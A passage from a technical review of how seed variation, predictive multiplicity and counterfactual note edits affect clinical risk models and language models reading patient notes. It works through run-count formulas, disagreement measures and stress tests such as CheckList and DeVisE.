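| Medicare and other insurance | 15.0 ± 2.0 | 94% ± 10% |

Even if no real gaps existed, 95% intervals would show gaps in about 1.5 of 29 tasks by chance, so perhaps half of the gender gaps are false alarms. The share of gender gaps that favoured men also depended heavily on the seed. Seed variation weakens the insurance finding much less, because insurance gaps appeared in about half of the tasks with almost any seed, nearly always in the same direction.

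### When training noise exceeds sampling error

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* appears to contradict Jordan, since it puts training variation at about twice the sampling error. The estimate comes from three runs, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with so few runs its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The ratio is also closer to 2.5 if the study's quoted sampling error of ±3.4 points is a 95% margin, since the standard error would then be about 1.7.

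Jordan's formula predicts a spread of about 1.1 points for a yes-or-no test with 1,000 questions and a 24% error rate. The Greek benchmark averages several kinds of question, so the comparison is loose, but a spread of 4.4 points is still far too large to be explained by independent errors.

This appears to be the same kind of instability as in the larger BERT. The two good runs differ by 0.2 points, while the third collapsed. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two, and omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. Many answers changed together, so the collapse is a real difference between models. Three runs are too few to show how often it happens.

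### How many runs, and what to compare

A team should keep the test patients the same in every run and divide the data with a different seed from the one used for training. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) used one seed for both the starting weights and the division into training and test sets. As the paper acknowledges, the spread it reports therefore reflects both training randomness and the choice of patients.

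The number of runs depends on σ, the standard deviation between runs, and on Δ, the smallest difference between two checkpoints that would matter. To detect Δ at the 5% level with 90% power, each checkpoint needs about:

runs ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28)σ / Δ]²

| Difference to detect | Runs per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 3σ | 3 |
| 2σ | 6 |
| σ | 21 |
| σ/2 | 84 |

With σ at 4.4 points, the Greek study would have needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm its largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. The formula assumes that σ is known, so a team planning only a few runs should add one or two.

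In practice, σ has to come from a pilot, and a small pilot measures it badly. If run results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true σ, as a multiple of the measured one, is:

| Runs in the pilot | Interval for the true σ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Ten runs per checkpoint are a reasonable start, because they can detect a difference of about 1.5σ and are likely to include at least one collapse if a third of runs collapse. Each measure needs its own σ. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), two training recipes had standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.016 in accuracy, but 0.008 and 0.009 in AUROC. As the paper notes, these figures come from three or four seeds on one fixed test set and are not confidence intervals.

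Both checkpoints should be scored on the same patients, so that hard cases count equally against both. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of 2,591 patients and model B on 9%. If the results are treated as separate samples, the one-point difference has a standard error of 0.81 points. If they are paired by patient, and only B is right on 4% of patients and only A on 3%, the standard error is √(0.07/2,591), or 0.52 points. The 95% interval still runs from just below zero to 2.0 points.

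That interval still covers only two particular models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance of a score into data variance, from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, from randomness in the model's answers. In paired comparisons, prediction variance was usually larger. That randomness arises when a finished model generates text, but the same division works for retraining, with patients in place of questions and training runs in place of answers.

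A team with ten fine-tuning runs from each of two checkpoints, A and B, can adapt the multi-bootstrap to get an interval that covers variation from both runs and test patients. In each round, the team should resample fine-tuning runs, instead of pre-trained checkpoints, separately for A and B. It should score both on the same resampled patients, keeping all of a patient's admissions together. Each round gives one difference between the two average scores, and the middle 95% of 2,000 such differences is the interval.

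The interval applies to these two checkpoints, not to new pre-training runs of the same kind. With only three runs, the interval would be too narrow, because resampling three values understates their variance by a third on average.

The same calculation works for the gap between two groups of patients. The team should build an interval for the gap itself rather than check whether the groups' separate intervals overlap, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) relies on overlap when it treats the error rates of groups defined by race and gender as statistically indistinct, though the overlap there is substantial.

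Each subgroup result should include the numbers of patients and outcomes behind it. With 49 patients and a 10% error rate, the interval extends about 5.6 points on either side of the estimate, even with unlimited runs. Narrowing it to one point on either side takes about 1,500 patients from that group.

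## Measuring disagreement about individual patients

Two models can make the same number of errors on the same test patients but make them on different people. Their average scores would then be equal, even though some patients would get opposite predictions. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, illustrate this with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The table recasts their example as a hospital with 25 patients in each row:

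| Patients | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Survived | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk | High risk |
| Second feature only | Died | High risk | High risk | Low risk | High risk |
| First feature only | Died | High risk | Low risk | High risk | High risk |
| Both features | Survived | High risk | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |

Each of the four models is wrong about 25 patients, and no linear model does better. Yet any two of the four disagree about 50 patients, and all four never agree about any patient. The hospital can't use accuracy to choose between the models, but its choice changes which patients are labeled high-risk.

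Marx and colleagues call such conflicts between equally good models predictive multiplicity. The equally good models form the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If h₀ is the model a hospital would normally use, R is the error rate and ε is a tolerance, the set contains every model h for which:

R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

The tolerance is a matter of judgement. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) uses two percentage points, while *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses three. Researchers can't list every neural network within the tolerance, so they sample the set by retraining with new seeds, which can miss the models that conflict most.

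Marx and colleagues define two measures of how much the choice of model affects individual predictions. Ambiguity is the share of patients whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the hospital switched to any single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

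The error rate limits discrepancy. When two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree about more patients than their errors add up to:

discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε

The four models in the table reach this limit, because 25 errors plus 25 errors make 50 disagreements.

### One patient, ten models

Suppose seven of ten models label a patient high risk and three say low risk. Ten models form 45 pairs. The seven form 21 agreeing pairs and the three form another 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 0.53. That is close to the minimum of 0.44, which comes from a five-five split with 20 agreeing pairs. The minimum is above zero because ten models can't all differ when there are only two possible labels.

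Lockfisch and colleagues therefore rescale the pairwise agreement A so that the most even split possible scores 0 and unanimity scores 1:

adjusted agreement = (A − A_min) / (1 − A_min)

For this patient, the result is (0.533 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.444) = 0.16. With two answers and an even number of models, the formula simplifies to the squared difference between the two shares, here (0.7 − 0.3)².

| Split | Agreeing pairs, out of 45 | Pairwise agreement | Adjusted agreement |
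|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 to 1 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 7 to 3 | 24 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 5 to 5 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The rescaling also makes it easier to compare tasks with different numbers of possible answers. With eight possible diagnoses instead of two, ten models could give such varied answers that only two of the 45 pairs agreed.

### Fifteen hundred medical-image models

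Lockfisch and colleagues used this measure on medical images, not on notes. They took networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs, gave each one a new output layer and trained the whole network. For each of the 20 combinations of five datasets and four architectures, they trained 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of the output layer. They trained another 500 models to test the effect of network size.

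The researchers counted a model as equal to the most accurate of the 50 in its group if the 95% confidence intervals for the two models' error rates overlapped. By this rule, all but two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group.

The rule is lenient, especially with few test images. The breast ultrasound test set had only 156, so with one architecture a model with an error rate of almost 22% could count as equal to one with 9.6%. Lockfisch and colleagues also applied McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. By this test, between 12% and 98% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images, depending on the combination. This comparison may be too strict, since the best of 50 scores is partly luck. Between 35% and 100% were indistinguishable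 from the first model they had trained.

The share of images with unstable predictions ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. A prediction counted as unstable if any of the 50 models gave a different answer from the rest, so the share depends on how many models a team trains. If each model independently had a 2% chance of giving a different answer about a patient, at least one would do so 18% of the time among ten models and 64% of the time among 50. Average pairwise disagreement doesn't grow just because a team trains more models, so it is better for comparing studies. In the group with 50% instability, two randomly chosen models disagreed about only 10.6% of the images on average.

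The larger networks in this study agreed more where they made fewer errors, although earlier theory had suggested that they would disagree more because they can learn more varied rules. On chest X-rays, accuracy and agreement barely changed, but the networks still went from unanimous to divided, or the reverse, on 5.2% of the images. A hospital that upgrades its model could therefore remove the arbitrariness for some patients and introduce it for others.

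### Why disagreement follows the error rate

Models that make more errors can disagree more often. Jordan derives that if the runs are calibrated as a group, their average error rate should equal the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree about a patient. For patients whose death a share q of the runs predicts, both are 2q(1 − q).

Lockfisch and colleagues expect this equality to hold for networks like theirs. Their own results, here for one architecture, fit it on some datasets much better than on others:

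| Images | Average error rate | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasounds | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| Retinal scans | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Abdominal scans | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |

On chest X-rays, even the best of the 50 models had an error rate of 16.4%, but two models disagreed only 2.7% of the time, probably because the models made many of the same mistakes. Low disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the error rate is low. Combining models or withholding predictions when they disagree can't catch errors that all the models share.

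Shared errors also occur with clinical text. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), two language models from different families extracted findings from 400 pathology reports and gave the same wrong answer for 504 items (14.0%). Some of these answers may have been acceptable, since the automated judge sometimes treated equivalent wordings as different. The models were given written instructions and a few examples rather than fine-tuned, so the result does not show how often fine-tuned models share errors.

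A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that a decision is clear-cut. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical decision ten times to each of 12 language models. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times. How much a model's answers varied was largely unrelated to how much physicians disagreed about the case.

### Health records and language models

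In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 recurrent networks on hospital records from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital, changing only the seed. The inputs included medications, laboratory values and the words of clinical notes. On the test set, the AUROC averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the calibration error was low, at about 0.016. Yet the highest and lowest risks predicted for the same patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

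That figure is the most extreme case among many patients and 200 models, so two randomly chosen models would usually differ far less. The spread was smaller on average for patients who survived, and it increased with age. Across seeds, models that did better for men tended to do worse for women (correlation −0.44).

Hamman and colleagues come closer to the fine-tuning of language models. They turned each row of a table into sentences of the form "The <column name> is <value>" and fine-tuned a language model on a small number of examples, using 40 seeds. Two of their datasets concern health:

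| Dataset | Training examples | Average accuracy | Patients with any conflict | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 64 | 78% | 6% | 2% |
| Heart | 512 | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 64 | 71% | 29% | 10% |
| Diabetes | 512 | 78% | 16% | 10% |

More training data reduced the share of patients with conflicting predictions on one dataset and tripled it on the other. Average disagreement was well below the error rate in every row, so here too the models must have shared many mistakes.

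A confident prediction was not always a stable one. Hamman and colleagues propose a measure that needs only one fine-tuned model. It slightly alters the numbers that represent a patient's text, x, to make k nearby points xᵢ, and compares the predicted probabilities f:

S(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

The score is high if the model is confident throughout the neighbourhood and its prediction hardly changes there. On the heart data with 128 training examples, the score's rank correlation with actual disagreement between models had a magnitude of 0.90, compared with 0.46 for the model's confidence alone. On an income dataset, computing the score took about 24 minutes, including training, while training and evaluating 100 models took more than nine hours. The score could help a team decide which patients to check first, but measuring how often models conflict still requires retraining.

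These inputs were short, standardised sentences, not doctors' notes. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a clinical language model repeatedly on admission notes and reported how often the resulting models disagreed about individual patients.

### Ordinary uncertainty or a fault of the model

A sceptic could say that this disagreement only reflects the uncertainty about patients' outcomes that doctors already know about. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) provides some support for this view. Training records show whether each patient died, not how likely death was, so the labels are a single random draw. If the same patients' outcomes could be drawn again, the same training procedure would produce a different model. George and colleagues argue that some of this variation is unavoidable, and that it tends to be larger for patients whose risk is near 50%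 or who have few similar patients in the data.

However, redrawn outcomes can't explain why models differ when they learned from identical labels. Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't require disagreement about the risk either, since every model could give a patient the same 40%. If p is the risk from one model and p̄ is the average over all models, the total uncertainty about the outcome has two parts:

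p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

| Predicted risks | Average risk | Total uncertainty | Uncertainty about the outcome given the risk | Disagreement about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models give 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Half give 10%, half give 70% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

A doctor who saw only the average would treat these two patients alike. Dusenberry and colleagues found that patients with similar average risks could have quite different spreads.

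Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared the effect of the seed with that of the training sample. They simulated patients with known risks and trained small models 100 times on 500 patients. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of a neural network's predictions spanned 49 percentage points when each run used new training patients, and about 14 points when only the seed changed. The seed's effect was thus little more than a quarter as large, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. The seed variation was avoidable, since a logistic regression with a deterministic training method had none and predicted about as well overall.

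Disagreement can also reveal an error that a developer can correct. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested Reconcile, a procedure that Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein had proposed. It collects the cases in which one model's predicted risk exceeds the other's by more than a set amount. Suppose model A gives 500 such patients an average risk of 40%, model B gives them 15%, and 80 of them, or 16%, die. Model A's predictions are clearly too high for this group, so the procedure lowers them, which improves the model's Brier score. It then repeats the comparison until the models disagree substantially about only a small share of cases.

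This method doesn't reveal any individual's true risk. It needs a group large enough for the observed death rate to be reliable. Behzad and colleagues tested its predictions on crime, income and credit data, not on patients. But it still answers the sceptic, because the models' disagreement identified a group for which at least one of them was wrong.

### How a treatment threshold changes the result

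Small differences in risk can lead to different treatment, while large ones may change nothing. Suppose a hospital treats every patient with a predicted risk of at least 7%, and ten models assess two invented patients:

| | Patient E | Patient F |
|---|---|---|
| Range of predicted risks | 6.6% to 7.8% | 20% to 45% |
| Models recommending treatment | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pairs of models with different decisions | 21 of 45 (47%) | 0 of 45 |

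The last row is 1 minus the pairwise agreement, which Miller and Blume call the decision flip rate. They measured it on data from a large trial of heart attack treatments, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days and the decision threshold was also about 7%. The neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Much of this variation was far above the threshold and so didn't change the treatment decision, but it could still make a doctor less confident in the stated risk.

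A shared threshold can also create conflicts between models that rank patients identically, if one model predicts a higher risk for every patient. Dusenberry and colleagues avoided this by setting a separate threshold for each of their 200 networks, so that each caught 70% of the deaths. The networks still disagreed about some patients, so differences in the general level of predicted risk can't be the only cause.

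If a hospital shows doctors the predicted risk instead of an alarm, a threshold-based count may miss important changes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts ambiguity and discrepancy to this situation by counting patients whose predicted risk changes by at least a chosen amount, such as ten percentage points.

Limited staff can also impose a threshold. If a care manager can call only 30 patients a month, whether a patient gets a call also depends on everyone else's predicted risk. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) studied lists of the highest-risk patients using Stanford health records. They trained ten neural networks with different seeds for each of four kinds of emergency admission. They compared pairs of lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients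 on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 30 with 20 patients in common score 20/40, or 0.5.

Shorter lists overlapped less, so the seed mattered most when there were the fewest places. Two networks put about 97% of all pairs of patients in the same order for emergency admissions of any cause, but only about 79% for diabetes admissions. In the any-cause lists of the 30 patients at highest risk, the share of women varied by about ten percentage points, or three patients, across the ten networks.

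## Testing behaviour with altered patient notes

Retraining can show that models disagree about a patient, but a team has to test specific behaviours to find out which details of the note each model responds to. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Each checks a contract, an explicit statement of what the model should do, worded so that a test result could prove it false.

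| Stress test | What the team does | Example for a mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Scores the ordinary test set separately for each group | AUROC for women and for men |
| Shifted | Scores the model on data that differ from the training data in a known way | AUROC on another hospital's notes |
| Contrastive | Changes one detail of a note and compares the two predictions | Predicted risk at a stated age of 40 and of 80 |

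Stratified and shifted tests need recorded outcomes, and a stratified test also needs enough patients in every group. A contrastive test needs neither.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic models of eye pressure from British participants in the UK Biobank, each with a different choice among closely correlated genetic variants. The models scored about equally on other British participants but varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.135, so the British score was almost no help in choosing a model for non-British participants.

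A shifted test measures a loss of accuracy but doesn't identify the cause. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold medical cases in a patient's own voice, and 12 open clinical language models lost about ten points of accuracy. The retellings also changed the text from third person to first person, and the study could not rule out that the settings used to generate them affected the results. Contrastive tests change less of the text, so they are better for finding which detail caused the loss.

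### CheckList

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this approach to language processing with CheckList, a method and a software tool. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

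- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction a known way. Adding "You are lame" to the complaint should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

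Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to versions of BERT and RoBERTa with the same fine-tuning data, a collection of question pairs. The models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Their accuracies were 91.1% and 91.3%, but they failed different tests:

| What the model should recognise | BERT, failures | RoBERTa, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Life "before becoming" and "after becoming" an agent are different | 100% | 0% |
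| Eating "before 10pm" and "after 10pm" are different | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| "Biased" and "not biased" are different | 18.6% | 0% |
| "More optimistic" and "less pessimistic" mean the same | 69.4% | 100% |

Chance in fine-tuning may explain some of these differences.

In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

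### Building a test for a mortality model

Clinicians and developers should agree on the expected behaviour before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it is too easy to call a rising age curve medically sensible in one model and a flat one fair in another. For a model that predicts death from admission notes, their list might begin like this:

| Edit | Type of test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| "Presents with" becomes "comes in with" | Invariance | Risk changes by less than half a point |
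| Age 73 becomes 74 | Invariance | Risk changes by less than half a point |
| Age 50 becomes 80 | Directional | Risk rises |
| Oxygen saturation of 97% becomes 82% | Directional | Risk rises |
| New short note describing cardiac arrest and septic shock | Minimum functionality | Risk is above the alarm threshold |

Cases like the last one matter because an ordinary test set contains few of them. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) generated test cases of critically ill patients with guidance from doctors. Their mortality models, which read 48 hours of intensive care measurements instead of notes, failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. The researchers trained three instances of each model with different starting weights. Their standard deviations combine variation across these instances with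 variation across three to five test sets, so they don't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

A program can then write the edits. It should use several wordings, such as "80-year-old", "80yo" and "aged 80", because a model may respond to one phrase and not another. If the model reads only the first 512 tokens, the edited phrase has to fall within that limit. In a long note, an inserted phrase can also push later words past the limit, which changes more of the input than the team intended.

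The next step is to check that each edited note still makes sense. In *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper from Ribeiro's), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put descriptions such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six language models. Their program used the age of 45 whenever the question did not open with an age, so the prefix could precede a case about a newborn. It also preceded a question about the statistics of a cohort study. The prefixes changed 20.3% of the answers, but some of those changes may be reactions to questions that no longer made sense. Purkayastha and colleagues call the test a stress test and not a clean causal intervention.

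To avoid such notes, a team can exclude conditions that occur in only one sex before editing gender, use a program to list every changed word, and have a clinician read a sample. The team should complete these steps without seeing the predictions, so that nobody discards a note because the result was inconvenient.

The team then runs every candidate checkpoint and every fine-tuning seed on the same pairs of notes. For note i and run r, the effect of the edit is:

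dᵢᵣ = s(fᵣ(xᵢ′)) − s(fᵣ(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the original note, xᵢ′ is the edited one, fᵣ is the risk predicted by run r, and s is the chosen scale, such as percentage points. Averaging d over the notes gives one mean effect per run. For each checkpoint, the team should report the average and standard deviation of these means across runs. It should also report how much d varies between notes and how often d has the wrong sign, because opposite changes cancel out in the mean.

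D'Amour and colleagues also check the rank correlation between the runs' ordinary scores and their stress test results. If the correlation is high, the ordinary scores are enough to identify the better-behaved models.

### DeVisE

The largest such test on hospital notes is DeVisE, which appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and was published by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues in March 2026. It produced 166,731 edited versions of 1,001 MIMIC-IV notes, each with a single change, such as raising a heart rate from 94 to 120. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used both the full notes and short templates that list only the patient's demographics and vital signs.

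A rise of ten does not mean the same for a pulse as for a temperature, so Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used clinical guidelines to divide each vital sign into five levels, from very low to very high, and measured how many levels each edit moved it. The models predicted whether the patient would die and which of four bands the length of stay would fall into.

The published version tests its eight language models zero-shot (without fine-tuning). Most predicted a higher risk of death as the vital signs became more severe. Llama 3.3 reacted much more strongly than the others, even when an edited value stayed at its original level. This difference did not show in its ordinary scores. On the full notes, its average precision (the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are correct) was 0.57 and its average recall was 0.73, compared with 0.56 and 0.72 for Qwen 2.5.

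According to the paper, two of the other models, OpenBioLLM and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, are built on the same Llama model. They did not overreact in the same way, so the shared pre-training can't have determined this behaviour. Their developers' further training must have changed it.

Stability can also mean that a model ignores the note. GPT-OSS-120B had an average precision of 0.47 and an average recall of 0.50 on the templates. A model that predicted survival for everyone would get these scores if about 7% of patients died. A random forest, a conventional method included for comparison, had an accuracy of 93% but identified no deaths. Models like these would pass every invariance test, so a team also needs directional tests.

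The same problem affects the comparison of zero-shot and fine-tuned models, which appears only in the 2025 preprint. It covers five models that predicted length of stay. The table shows the zero-shot results on templates when an edit changed the patient's age group. The percentages are the share of predictions that moved to a different band:

| Model, zero-shot | Edited to young adult | Edited to elderly |
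|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −1.0 days (20%) | +0.5 days (4%) |
| OpenBioLLM | −1.4 days (15%) | +1.6 days (36%) |
| Llama 3 | −2.2 days (52%) | +1.6 days (23%) |
| Meditron | −2.6 days (67%) | +0.9 days (37%) |
| Phi-4 | −4.3 days (67%) | +3.4 days (48%) |

Gender and ethnicity had much smaller effects, and fewer than 9% of predictions changed band. According to the preprint's text, all five models predicted shorter stays for Black patients, but its chart shows slightly longer stays for all five.

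After fine-tuning, the predicted stay hardly responded to demographic edits, and no prediction changed band. This is weak evidence of fairness, because four of the fine-tuned models had almost certainly learned to predict the same band for every patient. All four had an accuracy of 0.722 and an F1 score of 0.210 on the templates. A model that always predicted the most common band would get these scores if that band contained 72.2% of patients. Its F1 for that band would be 2 × 0.722 / 1.722 = 0.839, and averaging this with zeros for the other three bands gives 0.210. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also suspected that the uneven labels were responsible, and they left fine-tuning out of the published version. DeVisE therefore provides no evidence that fine-tuning itself makes a model less sensitive to demographics.

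On the templates, the five zero-shot models chose the right band for only 18% to 33% of patients, while guessing among the four bands would give 25%. Their responses to age are therefore weak evidence of how an accurate model would respond.

The source data need checking too. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used a language model to extract the vital signs from the notes and found errors in about 5% of cases. They report a mean temperature of 97.1°F with a standard deviation of 7.7°F, which is implausibly large for body temperature. A few Celsius readings mixed in with the Fahrenheit ones would explain the spread.

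### Separating the edit from its wording

A model may change its prediction because the patient's gender changed or simply because the text did. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence.

They therefore recommend a paraphrase of every note as a control. The paraphrase should change about as many tokens as the edit does, because longer changes have larger effects. In one of their tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%. For each note, they then calculate:

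Δᵢ = D(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − D(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

Here pᵢ, pᵢ′ and pᵢ″ are the model's predicted probabilities for the original, edited and paraphrased note, and D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. The edit has an effect beyond that of paraphrasing if the average Δ is above zero by more than chance would explain.

Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a 2025 study that had found language models more sensitive than doctors to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only five of their 120 tests were significant, all for emotional language in the smaller of two Llama models. The method can detect a strong effect, since swapping the gender changed 87% and 96% of the answers when they asked the models whether the patient was male. But it could have missed a moderate effect of gender, because they had only 100 cases and set a strict threshold for significance, and because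 a paraphrase can itself alter the meaning of a clinical note.

Turning off random word choice doesn't replace the comparison with paraphrases. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) turns it off and attributes the remaining changes to the phrase it inserts, such as a mention of the patient's insurance. In the MedPerturb data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model had effects larger than random word choice could explain, but 12 of those effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases. Inserting words could also explain why mentioning any ethnicity lowered the mean predicted risk for all three encoders that van Aken and colleagues tested.

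*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians in deciding whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority answer on 91.7% of decisions, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when a rewrite made the patient sound more emotional.

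A rewrite might change the medical picture as well as the tone. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. The changes in accuracy are averages over two edits of gender and two of tone:

| | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
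| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' answers were stable partly because cases were removed if the majority answer changed. The differences between the models are more informative. MedGemma was the least accurate on the original texts and the most stable after they were altered, though a model that is often wrong also has less accuracy to lose. The comparison with physicians doesn't separate the effect of changing gender from the effect of changing the wording in general, so a careful test would also include paraphrases.

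### Percentage points or log-odds

The size of an effect also depends on the scale. Suppose an edit raises model A's predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.33 and model B's from 0.10 to 0.13. Both risks rise by three percentage points. The log-odds of a risk p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and on this scale the two changes differ:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.14 |
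| Model B | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Model A, larger effect | 0.30 | 0.34 | 4 | 0.18 |

If model A's risk rises to 0.34, A is more sensitive than B in percentage points but less sensitive in log-odds. This may have happened with the word "transgender", which lowered the mean risk more in PubMedBERT than in BioBERT in percentage points, but possibly less in log-odds.

Log-odds are the better scale for comparing what two models have learned when one predicts higher risks overall. In a model with two outcomes, the log-odds are the difference between the two numbers that the output layer passes to softmax. Class balancing mainly adds a constant to this difference. With 10.5% mortality, full balancing multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 8.5. Model B's risks of 0.10 and 0.13 would become 0.49 and 0.56, so the effect would grow from 3 to 7.4 percentage points but stay the same in log-odds.

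Percentage points are better than log-odds for judging consequences. A rise in the predicted risk of death from 0.1% to 0.2% is a change of 0.69 in log-odds, but it adds only one predicted death per 1,000 patients. A team should report results on both scales and decide before the test which one it will use to rank the models.

Evaluators should calculate the log-odds for each patient before averaging. If one patient's risk rises from 1% to 2% and another's from 50% to 51%, the average change in log-odds is 0.37. Averaging the risks first gives a rise from 25.5% to 26.5%, which is a change of 0.05 in log-odds.

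Counting changed decisions can hide an effect. Yang and colleagues asked a language model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model was so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed its answer. A hospital's alarm threshold can hide effects in the same way, because a patient's score can shift without crossing it.

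### When the expected answer is uncertain

Age and sex can be legitimate risk factors, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to respond to them. Clinicians can usually say whether the risk should rise or fall, but not by how much. Comparing the death rates of 50- and 80-year-olds in the training data doesn't show how large the change should be, because the older patients also had more illnesses, and editing the age in a note leaves its illnesses unchanged. The right comparison is between patients of different ages with similar histories, but it still gives only an estimate from one hospital's records and may reflect how its doctors treated older people.

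For rare groups, there may be too few records for a usable estimate. Only 3.5% of the patients in DeVisE were Hispanic or Latino, about 35 people. A team can rewrite all 1,001 notes to describe Hispanic patients and measure the model's response precisely, but the rewritten notes add no real outcomes for checking whether that response is right. If clinicians know of no medical reason for a difference, they can require the model's output to stay the same. The team should report the effect without marking it as a pass or a failure when clinicians disagree.

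Edited notes may also be unlike any real note. DeVisE chose new vital signs with equal probability from the available values, so rare values appeared more often than they do in hospitals. It also changed systolic and diastolic blood pressure separately, although the two normally move together. A model's response to an impossible patient, such as a newborn aged 45, is of little interest. But a team shouldn't discard notes that are only unusual, such as one for an 85-year-old without medications, because models with equal scores are most likely to differ on combinations that the training data lacked.

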